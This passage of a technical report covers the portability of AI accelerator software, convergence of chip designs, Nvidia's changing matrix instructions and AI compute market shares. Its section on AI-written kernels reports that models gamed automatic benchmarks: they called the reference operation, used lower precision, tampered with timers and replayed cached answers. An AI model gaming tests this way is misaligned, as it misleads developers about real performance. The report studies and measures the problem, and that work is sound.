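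Because JAX users mostly don't write kernels, Google can change the TPU and recompile their programs. XLA can also compile the same program for Nvidia's GPUs. But it works best when the size of every matrix is known in advance, and a change of size can force it to compile again. It can also miss a faster way to arrange a computation that an expert would find. Google therefore added Pallas, an extension of JAX for writing kernels by hand, but Pallas code tuned for one TPU is partly tied to that chip again.

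PyTorch is harder to use this way because it normally runs operations one at a time, and researchers like to inspect the results as they go. A connector called PyTorch/XLA records the operations and passes them to XLA in batches. Recording has to stop whenever the program reads an intermediate value, so a program that runs well on a GPU may need restructuring for a TPU. Google has been developing a closer connection, TorchTPU, to reduce the need for such changes.

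### What the portability layers carry over

AMD's HIP is a language that resembles CUDA, and ROCm is the platform around it, with the drivers, compilers and libraries. A CUDA program ported to HIP computes the same thing but loses its tuning for warps of 32 threads, because AMD's data-centre GPUs run threads in groups of 64. HIP's compiler can also slow programs down. When a kernel uses many registers, the MI355X splits them into two halves. The chip can feed its matrix units from either half, but the compiler allows only one, so it adds instructions to move data across. Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler and assigned the registers themselves, which raised one attention kernel from 855 to 1,024 trillion FLOP/s, level with AMD's assembly version.

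Triton, a kernel language that resembles Python, hides more of the hardware from the programmer, who describes operations on whole tiles and leaves the compiler to divide the work among threads. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code automatically, so many people run Triton kernels without knowing it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) lists vLLM, a program for serving language models, and the FlashAttention library among the systems that use Triton in core components. Triton works on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes that its kernels still need to be optimised by hand for particular workloads and do not perform equally well on all GPUs.

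Meta tested whether Triton could work on chips other than GPUs, using its own MTIA 2i. The chip has a grid of 64 processing elements. In each, two small cores send commands to fixed units, one of which multiplies matrices. The chip has no warps, and software manages the queues that data passes through. Zhu and colleagues could not adapt Triton's GPU compiler to it, so they wrote a new one, keeping only the part that reads the language. They then moved 16 GPU kernels to the chip. Eleven ran unchanged and fast enough to use, and five needed rewriting. One problem was that some kernels relied on behaviour that Triton leaves undefined but GPUs happen to provide. IBM warned System/360 programmers against the same practice in its manual.

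When the team tested the operations that ten of Meta's models use, about 94.5% passed, and most of the failures came from limits in the chip itself. By mid-2025, Triton kernels made up half the layers in about 60 types of model that Meta ran on MTIA. Triton's matrix kernels exceeded 80% of the chip's theoretical limit and matched expert C++ code. However, the team reached that speed by adding commands to Triton for MTIA's special features, and kernels that use those commands no longer run on a GPU.

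Meta built its compiler with MLIR, an open toolkit for making compilers. MLIR provides the common parts of a compiler, but a chipmaker must still write the part that adapts programs to its chip. MLIR therefore doesn't make programs portable by itself, although it is sometimes listed as a portability layer.

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA for its Ascend chips, includes a kernel language, libraries and an adapter for PyTorch. The adapter lets PyTorch models that use only standard operations run on Ascend chips. Custom CUDA kernels need rewriting, because an Ascend core has separate matrix and vector units and the programmer must move data between their memories. Code written directly for CANN is tied to Huawei's chips.

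Nvidia now has its own way of programming in tiles. Nvidia says the programmer writes code for a whole block, and the compiler decides how many threads to use and what each one does. The same source code can then run on different generations of Nvidia's GPUs, which helps because tensor-core features vary between generations, but it still can't run on other companies' chips. Amazon has a tile-based language for its own accelerators. Hu and colleagues, who offer one for AMD's, found that the tiles and operations the programmer uses could stay the same on Nvidia and AMD chips, but the underlying schedules and memory layouts had to differ.

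### How much speed is lost

Hu and colleagues also compared the speed of existing software on two AMD GPUs, the MI325X and MI355X, with that of kernels they wrote for those chips. The table, calculated from their results, shows the existing software's speed as a share of the new kernels' speed.

| Software | Operation | Share of the AMD-specific kernels' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | Matrix multiplication | 33–77% |
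| Triton | Attention, forward pass | 22–83% |
| PyTorch's built-in attention | Attention, forward pass | 22–77% |
| Mojo, another portable language | Attention, forward pass | about 50% |
| AMD's own assembly library | Attention, forward pass | 48–100% |

AMD's own library sometimes ran at half speed, so portability cannot explain the whole loss. Part of the loss occurs because few kernels have been tuned for these chips. On one common kind of backward pass, AMD's library reached only 30% of the best speed and PyTorch reached 24%. Several of the researchers work for AMD. The tests used a preview release of AMD's software and the results date from November 2025, so AMD may have closed some of these gaps since.

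Speed differences between languages on a single chip can also mislead. *zkDuel* (2026) compares CUDA and Triton on a cryptographic calculation in which each run launches hundreds of small kernels. In one setting, CUDA was 4.0 times as fast overall. But the GPU was executing no kernel for 91% of Triton's running time, largely because Triton's Python software took 11 to 22 microseconds to launch each kernel, compared with 3 to 4 for CUDA. Counting only the time inside kernels, CUDA was 1.38 times as fast. After the researchers replaced one hand-written step with Triton's built-in version, Triton's kernels took 92% to 105% as long as CUDA's. Most of Triton's apparent slowness came from its launch software and one badly expressed operation.

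Triton is poorly suited to some other programs. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) uses a calculation in which the amount of work per thread is unknown at launch, and finds differences of about a factor of ten between CUDA C++, Rust and Triton. Neither workload comes from AI. Triton is better suited to the regular matrix operations of neural networks, so the smaller losses are the better guide for AI software.

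If portable code reaches 70% of the speed of tuned code, a rival chip has to offer about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar to break even, not counting the cost of switching. A large company may prefer to pay engineers to write better kernels, since recovering the lost 30% across thousands of chips is worth far more than their salaries. A small company usually cannot afford this, so it relies on code that others have already tuned.

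### Can AI systems write the missing kernels?

AI systems could reduce these costs by doing the engineers' work. Writing kernels suits them because a program can automatically compile each attempt, check its output against a reference and measure its speed. The model can use the results to try again, or a developer can use them to train it. A chipmaker with few experts could fill out its libraries this way.

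The automatic scoring is also the main weakness of the evidence, because models find ways to score well without writing a good kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of false solution that appeared in training. In one, the model called the standard PyTorch operation it was supposed to replace. In another, it did the same and then passed the result through a custom kernel that copied it unchanged.

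*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores AI-written kernels against the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for such tricks. The most common, found in 259 kernels, was calculating in a less precise number format than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions to report shorter times, and 67 saved the correct answers during the accuracy check and replayed them during the timed run.

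Faulty tests can also overstate the speed of kernels that don't cheat. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, models try to replace PyTorch programs with faster ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects the benchmark by letting the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a reduced-precision format that runs on tensor cores, and by checking the kernels on hidden inputs. Switching to TF32 made Nvidia's matrix library 2.5 times as fast on Boehm's GPU, so without the first correction, a kernel could seem fast just because it used tensor cores that the baseline left idle.

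After both corrections, 453 kernels from five models still beat PyTorch. Two language models then reviewed each kernel's code, and the audit confirmed six remaining cheats, about 1%. The audit could have missed tricks that neither reviewer recognised, and a kernel that passes the tests may still be wrong for some inputs. Even so, the result is good evidence that current models can write kernels that beat PyTorch's without cheating.

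A model-written kernel that beats PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU is weaker evidence about the cost of switching, because it makes that GPU more attractive. That cost falls only if models also write good kernels for chips with less documentation and fewer examples to learn from. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues judged that models still struggled to use new hardware features, though they have improved since. Meta's port was a more direct test of switching, and it relied on a new compiler, which let 11 of the 16 kernels run unchanged. AI systems may well make such compilers cheaper to build and help rewrite the kernels that do not carry over. They will find it harder to write the code for communication between thousands of chips, because each test needs time on a large and expensive cluster.

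## Are AI chip designs becoming alike?

The amount of work needed to move a kernel to another chip depends on how much the two chips' designs differ. If makers were settling on similar designs, compilers would have less to translate, and companies could agree more easily on a common instruction set. Matrix multiplication takes up most of an accelerator's time, so differences in how chips do it matter most.

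### One multiplication on five chips

To multiply two large matrices, a chip first has to fetch them from main memory. On most accelerators, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Only a small part of each matrix fits close to the arithmetic units, so the chip works through the matrices one tile at a time.

On Nvidia's B200, a copying unit called the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) moves each tile into the shared memory of a streaming multiprocessor. A warp then issues a matrix instruction, and the tensor core multiplies the tiles and adds the products to running totals. The totals are held in Tensor Memory, a separate memory that Nvidia added with the Blackwell generation. As *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs* (2025) explains, a program has to copy them into registers before doing any other calculation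 with them.

Google's TPU uses a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each cell holds one number from matrix B. The numbers from matrix A flow across the grid, and each cell multiplies the passing number by its own, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down. Suppose a column of two cells holds 3 and 4, and the row (1, 2) enters. The top cell produces 1 × 3 = 3, the bottom cell adds 2 × 4, and the result, 11, comes out below. The chip fetches each number from A only once for a whole row of cells. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, which has 128 megabytes of on-chip memory and a separate vector unit for the steps between multiplications.

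Amazon's Trainium3 also multiplies with systolic arrays. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for Amazon's kernel language, each of the chip's eight cores has a grid of 128 × 128 cells, with 32 megabytes of memory for inputs and 2 for results. One instruction loads a tile of one matrix into the grid, and another streams a tile of the second matrix through it. For 16-bit numbers, the loaded tile can be no larger than the grid and the streamed tile no larger than 128 × 512, so multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 multiply instructions.

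Huawei's Ascend chips multiply 16-bit numbers in blocks of 16 × 16. A program copies tiles from main memory into a large buffer, then into two small buffers that feed the matrix unit. The results collect in a fourth buffer.

Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with about 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. It has no HBM and no large matrix unit. During training, the model's intermediate results stay on the wafer while its parameters stream in from outside. When a parameter reaches a core, it triggers the multiplications that need it, and the cores then add their partial sums across the wafer.

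| Chip | Local memory | Multiplication hardware | What decides the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Shared memory and Tensor Memory in each multiprocessor | Tensor cores | The kernel's instructions, with hardware switching between warps |
| Google TPU 8t | 128 MB | Systolic arrays | Mostly the compiler |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 34 MB in each of 8 cores | Systolic arrays of 128 × 128 cells | The compiler or the kernel's programmer |
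| Huawei Ascend | Separate buffers for the matrix and vector units | Units that multiply 16 × 16 blocks | The compiler or the kernel's programmer |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB across the wafer | Multiply-add units in every core | The arrival of data |

All the designs except Cerebras's combine a matrix unit with HBM and a smaller local memory that software manages directly. All five makers also supply fast links for joining chips or whole systems, and some now add hardware just for exchanging results, such as the 20 small cores in Trainium3. The chips differ in the size and shape of their matrix units, where running totals go, and what controls the timing. A fast kernel depends on these details, so it does not carry over even between chips with the same main parts.

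Number formats have converged further. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has published formats called MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which 32 numbers of 8 or 4 bits share one scale factor. Trainium3 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips both support them, though Nvidia also promotes its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, in which 16 numbers share a scale factor. But chips that share a format can still require programs to arrange the numbers differently in memory. To multiply matrices in the MX formats, Trainium3 needs the numbers packed in fours. In a row of 512, the first number is packed with those originally 128, 256 and 384 places after it. Programmers writing a kernel for another chip would have no reason to pack the numbers this way.

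### What GPUs have in common

Abraham and Okoli made the most systematic comparison of GPU designs. For their March 2026 study, they went through more than 5,000 pages of manuals, patents and reverse-engineering notes on 16 designs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. They found ten features that all four makers share:

1. Threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction together.
2. When threads take different branches, the chip switches off those that are not on the current branch.
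3. The more registers each thread uses, the fewer threads fit on a core.
4. Programmers manage a small, fast local memory.
5. The chip can switch from one group of threads to another at no cost.
6. Memory comes in layers, from small and fast to large and slow.
7. A thread can read and update a number in memory without interference from other threads.
8. The threads of a block can wait for each other at a barrier.
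9. Each thread can look up its own number.
10. Data can move in the background, and a program can wait for it to arrive.

Another six features work the same way across chips but have different settings, which a program could look up. They are the number of threads in a group (8 to 64), the size of the local memory (about 60 to 512 kilobytes), the number of registers per thread, the number of threads per block, the number of named barriers, and support for 64-bit arithmetic.

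GPU makers' approaches are incompatible in six areas. Abraham and Okoli propose a common instruction set for GPUs and suggest how it could handle each incompatibility.

| Area | How the makers differ | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Nvidia tracks each thread's position in hardware; AMD and Intel rely on the compiler; Apple uses a hardware stack | Let programs use ordinary "if" and "loop" statements and hide the mechanism |
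| Calculations shared by a whole group | AMD has a separate unit for them; the others do not | Leave the choice to the compiler |
| Levels of thread grouping | Nvidia has four; the others have three | Require three and make the fourth optional |
| Matrix multiplication | Tile sizes and data flows are incompatible | Make it optional, hide how it works and let programs look up the tile sizes |
| Order of memory operations | Each maker has its own method | Adopt one set of rules |
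| Fixed-function units | Programs call them in different ways | Hide how they work |

The proposed GPU standard is least precise about the matrix unit, which does most of the computation in AI. It leaves most of the unit's behaviour out of the common specification. A program could find out which tile sizes a chip accepts, but not where to put the data or how to keep the unit busy. System/360 and ARM became standards partly because they precisely defined the interface between hardware and software.

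The test that combined about 17 million numbers was one of three, each run on two chips. The common version uses only operations that all four makers share, and the table shows its speed as a fraction of the maker-specific version's speed.

| Program | Nvidia T4 | Apple M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 126.1% | 101.2% |
| Combining about 17 million numbers into one | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| Sorting about 17 million numbers into 256 bins and counting them | 100.4% | 102.1% |

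The common version matched or beat the maker-specific one in four of the six tests, though Abraham and Okoli report five in their summary. It reached 97.8% of the maker-specific version's performance in the fifth test and 62.5% in the sixth. In the sixth, the common version lacked an instruction for direct exchange between threads, so it made five trips through shared memory and waited at a barrier each time. All four makers' chips have such an instruction, so Abraham and Okoli add it as an eleventh shared feature. They expect every test to exceed 95% with this change, but they have not tested it.

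The matrix result is weak evidence. The Nvidia-specific kernel reached 0.72 trillion FLOP/s, about 9% of the 8 trillion that Nvidia's own library reaches on the same chip, while the common version reached 0.91 trillion. A kernel this slow was gaining little from Nvidia's special features, so removing them could do little harm. The test also used 32-bit numbers, which the T4's tensor cores do not accept, so it did not involve a matrix unit.

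The study also excludes accelerators that are not GPUs, such as the TPU, Trainium and Ascend. It is good evidence that GPU makers have converged on the same way of running threads, which would make it easier to design a portable language for general programs. It does not show that AI chips as a whole have converged, or that portable code can use their matrix units well.

### The physical argument for convergence

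Abraham and Okoli attribute the shared features to physics rather than convention. At modern chip sizes, they write, fetching an instruction takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as one simple calculation. A chip that fetched a new instruction for every calculation would spend most of its energy on fetching, so designers make many threads share each instruction. Data from main memory takes 100 to 800 clock cycles to arrive, which is why a GPU needs other groups of threads to switch to. The number of groups that fit on a core is

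O = F / (R × W × w), rounded down,

where F is the size of the register memory in bytes, R the number of registers per thread, W the number of threads in a group and w the number of bytes in a register. Nvidia's multiprocessors have 256 kilobytes of register memory, groups of 32 threads and 4-byte registers. If each thread uses 64 registers, 32 groups fit. If each uses 128, only 16 fit, and the chip has fewer groups to run while others wait for data. Any maker with a fixed area of silicon faces the same trade-off.

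The same reasoning explains why accelerators have matrix units. An ordinary multiply-add instruction on an Nvidia GPU performs 64 operations, two for each of the 32 threads in a warp. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) counts 8,192 for one instruction on Nvidia's first tensor cores, so each instruction fetched does 128 times as much work. Local memory also saves energy, because a chip that works in tiles of n × n numbers performs about n operations for each number it fetches.

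However, designers can meet these physical constraints in several ways. A TPU relies on its compiler's planning instead of groups of waiting threads. Cerebras avoids fetching data from HBM by spreading memory across a whole wafer. Some of the similarity between GPUs also looks like convention. All four makers in the study allow up to 1,024 threads per block, although this number has no physical advantage. It matches the limit in Direct3D 11, a Microsoft graphics standard that makers of PC graphics chips have supported for years.

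Even where physics requires a component, designers can still choose its interface. The physical argument therefore gives good reason to expect future accelerators to have matrix units and local memory, but little reason to expect them to run each other's programs.

### The argument for specialisation

In 2019 the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson argued that designers would need specialised chips to keep making computers faster, because general-purpose processors were no longer improving quickly. If general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, they catch up with a specialised chip that is ten times as fast in less than seven years. If they double every ten years, they take 33 years, which gives the specialised chip much longer to repay its development cost.

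The economists Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth added that specialisation can reinforce itself. When some users move to specialised chips, general-purpose chips have fewer buyers to pay for the next generation. They then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch. This is Arthur's increasing returns in reverse, since each user who leaves makes general-purpose chips less attractive to those who remain.

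These arguments were about AI chips replacing ordinary processors, but the same pressure now exists within AI. In training, a model processes many tokens at once, so the chip can reuse each parameter it fetches. In inference (running a finished model), the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one unless it serves many users together. Training therefore depends more on fast arithmetic and inference more on fast memory.

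In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i). Based on Gupta and Mugazambi's figures, the 8t can perform about 1,930 operations on 4-bit numbers for each byte it reads from HBM, and the 8i about 1,170. The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as the 8t. It also has an engine for combining results from different cores, in place of the 8t's units that help look up scattered data.

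Even the networks of Google's 8t and 8i differ. The 8t's chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, which suits chips that exchange data mainly with their neighbours. In a grid of 1,024 chips (8 × 8 × 16), the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Many recent models consist of specialised parts spread across chips, so a token may have to go to any chip. For these models, Google gave the 8i a network in which the longest route among 1,024 chips takes at most seven steps.

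Other makers also sell chips designed mainly for inference. i-SCOOP, a technology website, notes that Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU relies heavily on on-chip memory, as Cerebras's chips do. A company that buys only from Nvidia may therefore have two quite different kinds of accelerator.

But Google has limited the split. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both new TPUs can run either kind of work. The same JAX or PyTorch code also runs on both. ServeTheHome, which reported on a technical presentation of the 8i, found the chip broadly similar to earlier TPU designs for inference. The two chips differ more in their memory, network and supporting units than in how software uses them.

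There is also an economic limit to specialisation. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law How AI Scaling Laws Shape Computer Architecture*, models a designer who divides a chip between specialised and programmable hardware. In his formula, S is the share of the work for which more computing keeps improving the result, and R is how many times as efficient specialised hardware is on the rest. If the designer gives a share x of the chip to specialised hardware, the running time is

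T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

The first term falls as x grows, while the second rises because the programmable part shrinks. If R = 10 and S = 0.5, the best share of the chip for specialised hardware is one-sixth, which cuts the running time from 1 to 0.8. If S rises to 0.9, the best share is zero. In general, specialised hardware is worth including only if S is less than 1 − 1/R.

Lu's result depends on assuming that the work that keeps yielding gains can run only on the programmable part. Matrix multiplication is that kind of work, yet most engineers would call a matrix unit specialised. Lu avoids the contradiction by counting hardware for general matrix arithmetic as programmable. His model is therefore best read as a warning against building the details of one AI model into a chip. It suggests that accelerators will stay flexible, but flexible chips from different makers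 can still be incompatible.

### How models and chips adapt to each other

Models influence chip design, and chips influence which models succeed. Hooker calls the second effect the hardware lottery: a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were too slow at matrix multiplication to train large networks. Progress came after researchers repurposed graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

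Capsule networks are one design that lost the lottery. They were meant to recognise images while keeping track of how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker cites a 2019 study that found they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because many of their operations were not large matrix multiplications.

Chipmakers then design chips for the models that have succeeded. Google sized the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i to hold the data that a reasoning model stores about earlier tokens. AWS added an instruction to Trainium3 that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the previous method, mainly to speed up a step in attention. Researchers also adapt their algorithms to the chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites FlashAttention, which reorganises attention around the way accelerators read memory. Each adjustment makes the Transformer,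 the type of network behind most current language models, a little harder to replace.

Most makers are designing chips for the same models, which is a strong reason for the chips to become alike. The similarity could therefore end if the models changed. A new chip takes two or three years to develop, as Yazdanbakhsh notes, while models change within months. Hooker adds that a chip pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore put most of their effort into operations they expect models to keep using, especially matrix multiplication.

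A new type of model would disrupt chip design less if it still used large matrices. Yazdanbakhsh worries that hardware built for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. But most text-diffusion models contain Transformer layers, so existing matrix units would still suit them. Text-diffusion models also do more arithmetic for each parameter they read, which could weaken the case for separate inference chips. Mamba, another alternative to the Transformer, originally relied on an operation that matrix units could not speed up. Its designers built the second version so that most of its computation is matrix multiplication.

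A model that made little use of large matrices would be far more disruptive. Matrix units would sit idle, Nvidia's tuned libraries would lose much of their value, and chipmakers would probably try many different designs again. This is less likely to happen because researchers tend to drop ideas that run badly on the chips they have, an effect known as the hardware lottery.

### Nvidia's changing matrix instructions

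Even if every company bought its chips from Nvidia, engineers would not have a stable design to program for. Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for its virtual instruction set, lists stability across several GPU generations as a goal. Nvidia has largely achieved this for ordinary instructions, but it has repeatedly changed how programs use tensor cores.

| Generation | Example | Main matrix instruction | How it works |
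|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | V100 | HMMA | One warp multiplies small tiles held in its registers |
| Ampere (2020) | A100 | mma.sync | The tile shape changes, and the chip can copy data to shared memory in the background |
| Hopper (2022) | H100 | WGMMA | Four warps act together, and the tensor core reads tiles from shared memory |
| Blackwell, data centre (2024) | B200 | tcgen05.mma | One warp can start the operation, and the totals go into Tensor Memory |
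| Blackwell, consumer (2025) | RTX 5090 | mma.sync | The chip has no Tensor Memory and does not support tcgen05 |

Each change had an engineering reason. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) points out that four warps had to synchronise before every matrix instruction on Hopper, and that Blackwell removed this requirement. But removing it also made much of the code written for groups of four warps obsolete.

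The data-centre B200 and the consumer RTX 5090 differ even though they belong to the same generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), which presents attention kernels for the data-centre chips, kernels written for the consumer version must be redesigned to make full use of the data-centre version. *CAKE* (2026), a system in which AI agents help write kernels, treats each version as a separate target. Its compiler reports an error if the chip does not match exactly, rather than trying to adapt the kernel.

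Older instructions often still work on new chips, but they can leave the fastest hardware unused. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) tested the older mma.sync instruction with 8-bit numbers on the H100 and found that the chip converted them to 16 bits and used its 16-bit units. The program still produced an answer, but without the usual doubling in speed from 8-bit numbers. The same happened on the B200, whose newest tensor cores can be used only through tcgen05 instructions.

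Nvidia has kept more of its hardware for moving data. The B200 retains the TMA, a copying unit from the Hopper-generation H100, and *When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) found that the same rules for when to use it held on both chips. The TMA's advantage over the older copying method has grown, though. On the B200, kernels that used the TMA were faster in 320 of 324 test cases and tied in the other four. The median speedup was 2.12 times, compared with 1.24 on the H100. The B200's tensor cores work about twice as fast as the H100's, so the older method can no longer supply them with data quickly enough.

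*GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026), a GPU simulator, gives a rough idea of the overall change from Hopper to Blackwell. Its developers had to modify 11.3% of the simulator's core to add support for Blackwell. They then compared two versions of FlashAttention on a simulated B200. The version designed for Blackwell was faster than the one designed for Hopper, even after they had replaced the older version's instructions with Blackwell equivalents, because Blackwell favoured larger tiles and a different division of the work. The developers had no B200 to measure and could check the simulation only roughly against published results.

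The tensor cores also provide a growing share of the chip's computing power. Their peak rate for 16-bit numbers rose from 125 trillion FLOP/s on the V100 to 989 trillion on the H100, while the ordinary arithmetic units sped up much less. Nvidia's most stable instructions therefore control a shrinking share of its chips' performance.

Amazon, with a much smaller share of the market, has changed its matrix hardware less. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes a 128-by-128 grid of cells in the first Trainium, and Trainium3 has one the same size. For the new 8-bit and 4-bit formats, each cell multiplies four pairs of numbers at a time instead of one. Programmers have to pack their data differently to use these formats, but kernels for 16-bit numbers can keep the same tiles.

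## Is the market settling on one design?

A market can settle on one design while others remain on sale, as happened when most personal computer buyers chose x86. The AI chip market would have settled if most of the world's AI computing ran on one maker's chips and customers stayed with that maker when they had a real alternative. Most AI computing runs on Nvidia's chips, but it is harder to judge whether customers would stay, because Google began selling its chips to other companies only in 2026 and governments limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

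### Who makes the world's AI compute

By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for about 65% of the AI computing power sold in recent years, and Google's for about 18%. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research organisation builds from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Because chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e):

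H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate / an H100's peak 8-bit rate)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3.

The unit compares chips by their peak rate. It ignores memory, networks and software, which all affect how much of that rate a real program reaches. For example, Epoch AI projects that if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, it will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference.

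Epoch AI estimates that the makers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google's TPUs accounted for almost 4 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 0.9 million H100e, and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 equals about 0.7 million. AMD rarely reports its AI chip revenue separately, but it disclosed more than $5 billion for 2024, about a twentieth of what Nvidia earned from AI computing over nearly the same period. Epoch AI thinks the chips it does not track, including those of Cerebras, Meta and Microsoft, probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

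Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

Epoch's data overstate the decline in Nvidia's share because they start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. Nvidia's share therefore starts near 100%, although Google was already using TPUs in 2017. Growth between 2024 and 2025 is a fairer comparison. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and Huawei's output also roughly tripled. Amazon's grew by a factor of two to three, depending on how many older chips it made in 2024. Google's spending on TPUs rose by about 70%, but spending is a poor measure of computing power when a new generation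 of chips is replacing an old one. These figures do not clearly show Nvidia losing share by the end of 2025.

These figures could soon be out of date. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the makers it tracks combined had sold by the end of 2025.

### Who owns it and who uses it

Five American companies own most of this computing power: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100e. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

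AI developers often rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows the main chips behind each estimate.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nvidia |
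| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Nvidia |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of all the computing power sold. The rest was not yet in operation or was used for things like choosing advertisements, running other companies' AI products and smaller research projects. Many of these users can't afford to adapt their software to a new chip, so they have more reason to stay with Nvidia.

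### Counting models instead of compute

The models these other developers publish sometimes indicate which chips they used. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) covers 3,876 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Of these, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of training on Nvidia hardware, and at least 40% gave no sign of which chips their developers had used.

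Among models with some indication of what hardware they used, Nvidia's share was at least 68%. If the models with undisclosed hardware are included, its share would be 41% if none of them used Nvidia chips and more than 80% if all of them did.

The researchers' software searched each model's description, research paper and code for terms such as "cuda" and "TPU". If the evidence was weak, it used a language model to decide. This method may count too many models as trained on Nvidia chips, because PyTorch's AMD version also uses the name "cuda" for the accelerator, and a model's code may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model.

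The 68% from this audit is close to Epoch's 65%, but one figure counts models and the other counts compute. Suppose 99 developers each adapt a model on one Nvidia GPU, while a company trains one model on 10,000 TPUs for the same length of time. Nvidia would have 99% of the models but only about 1% of the compute. The model count shows which chips most developers know how to use, and therefore where new software is likely to appear first. A verifier would mostly care about the compute count, because it shows which chips could carry out the largest training runs.

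Chip mentions in AI research papers are another measure of familiarity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts these mentions and projects about 49,000 for 2026, with Nvidia still the default choice. The count gives a paper the same weight whether it used one GPU or a thousand.

### Why large companies use several designs

A developer can train and run leading models without committing to one chip design, as Anthropic does. Epoch estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power behind Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, and TPUs and Nvidia GPUs accounted for the rest. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia chips. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia but has also been publicly linked to TPUs and Trainium. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says which chips it used for which model.

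Price is a strong reason to look beyond Nvidia. The table combines Epoch's estimates of price and computing power.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Estimated price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, in a GB200 system | 2.53 | $33,000–42,000 | $13,000–16,600 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | $9,800–14,700 | $4,300–6,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about $4,000 | about $6,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

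The prices for Google and Amazon are what they pay their suppliers, so they exclude the cost of the companies' own design teams and software. The gap with Nvidia's prices is still large, and most of it is Nvidia's profit. Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and a TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500, and the two chips have similar computing power. A company that buys enough chips can save a lot by having its own made. Huawei's price is only an assumption, and its chip compares much better on memory bandwidth per dollar, where it may match Nvidia's newer B300.

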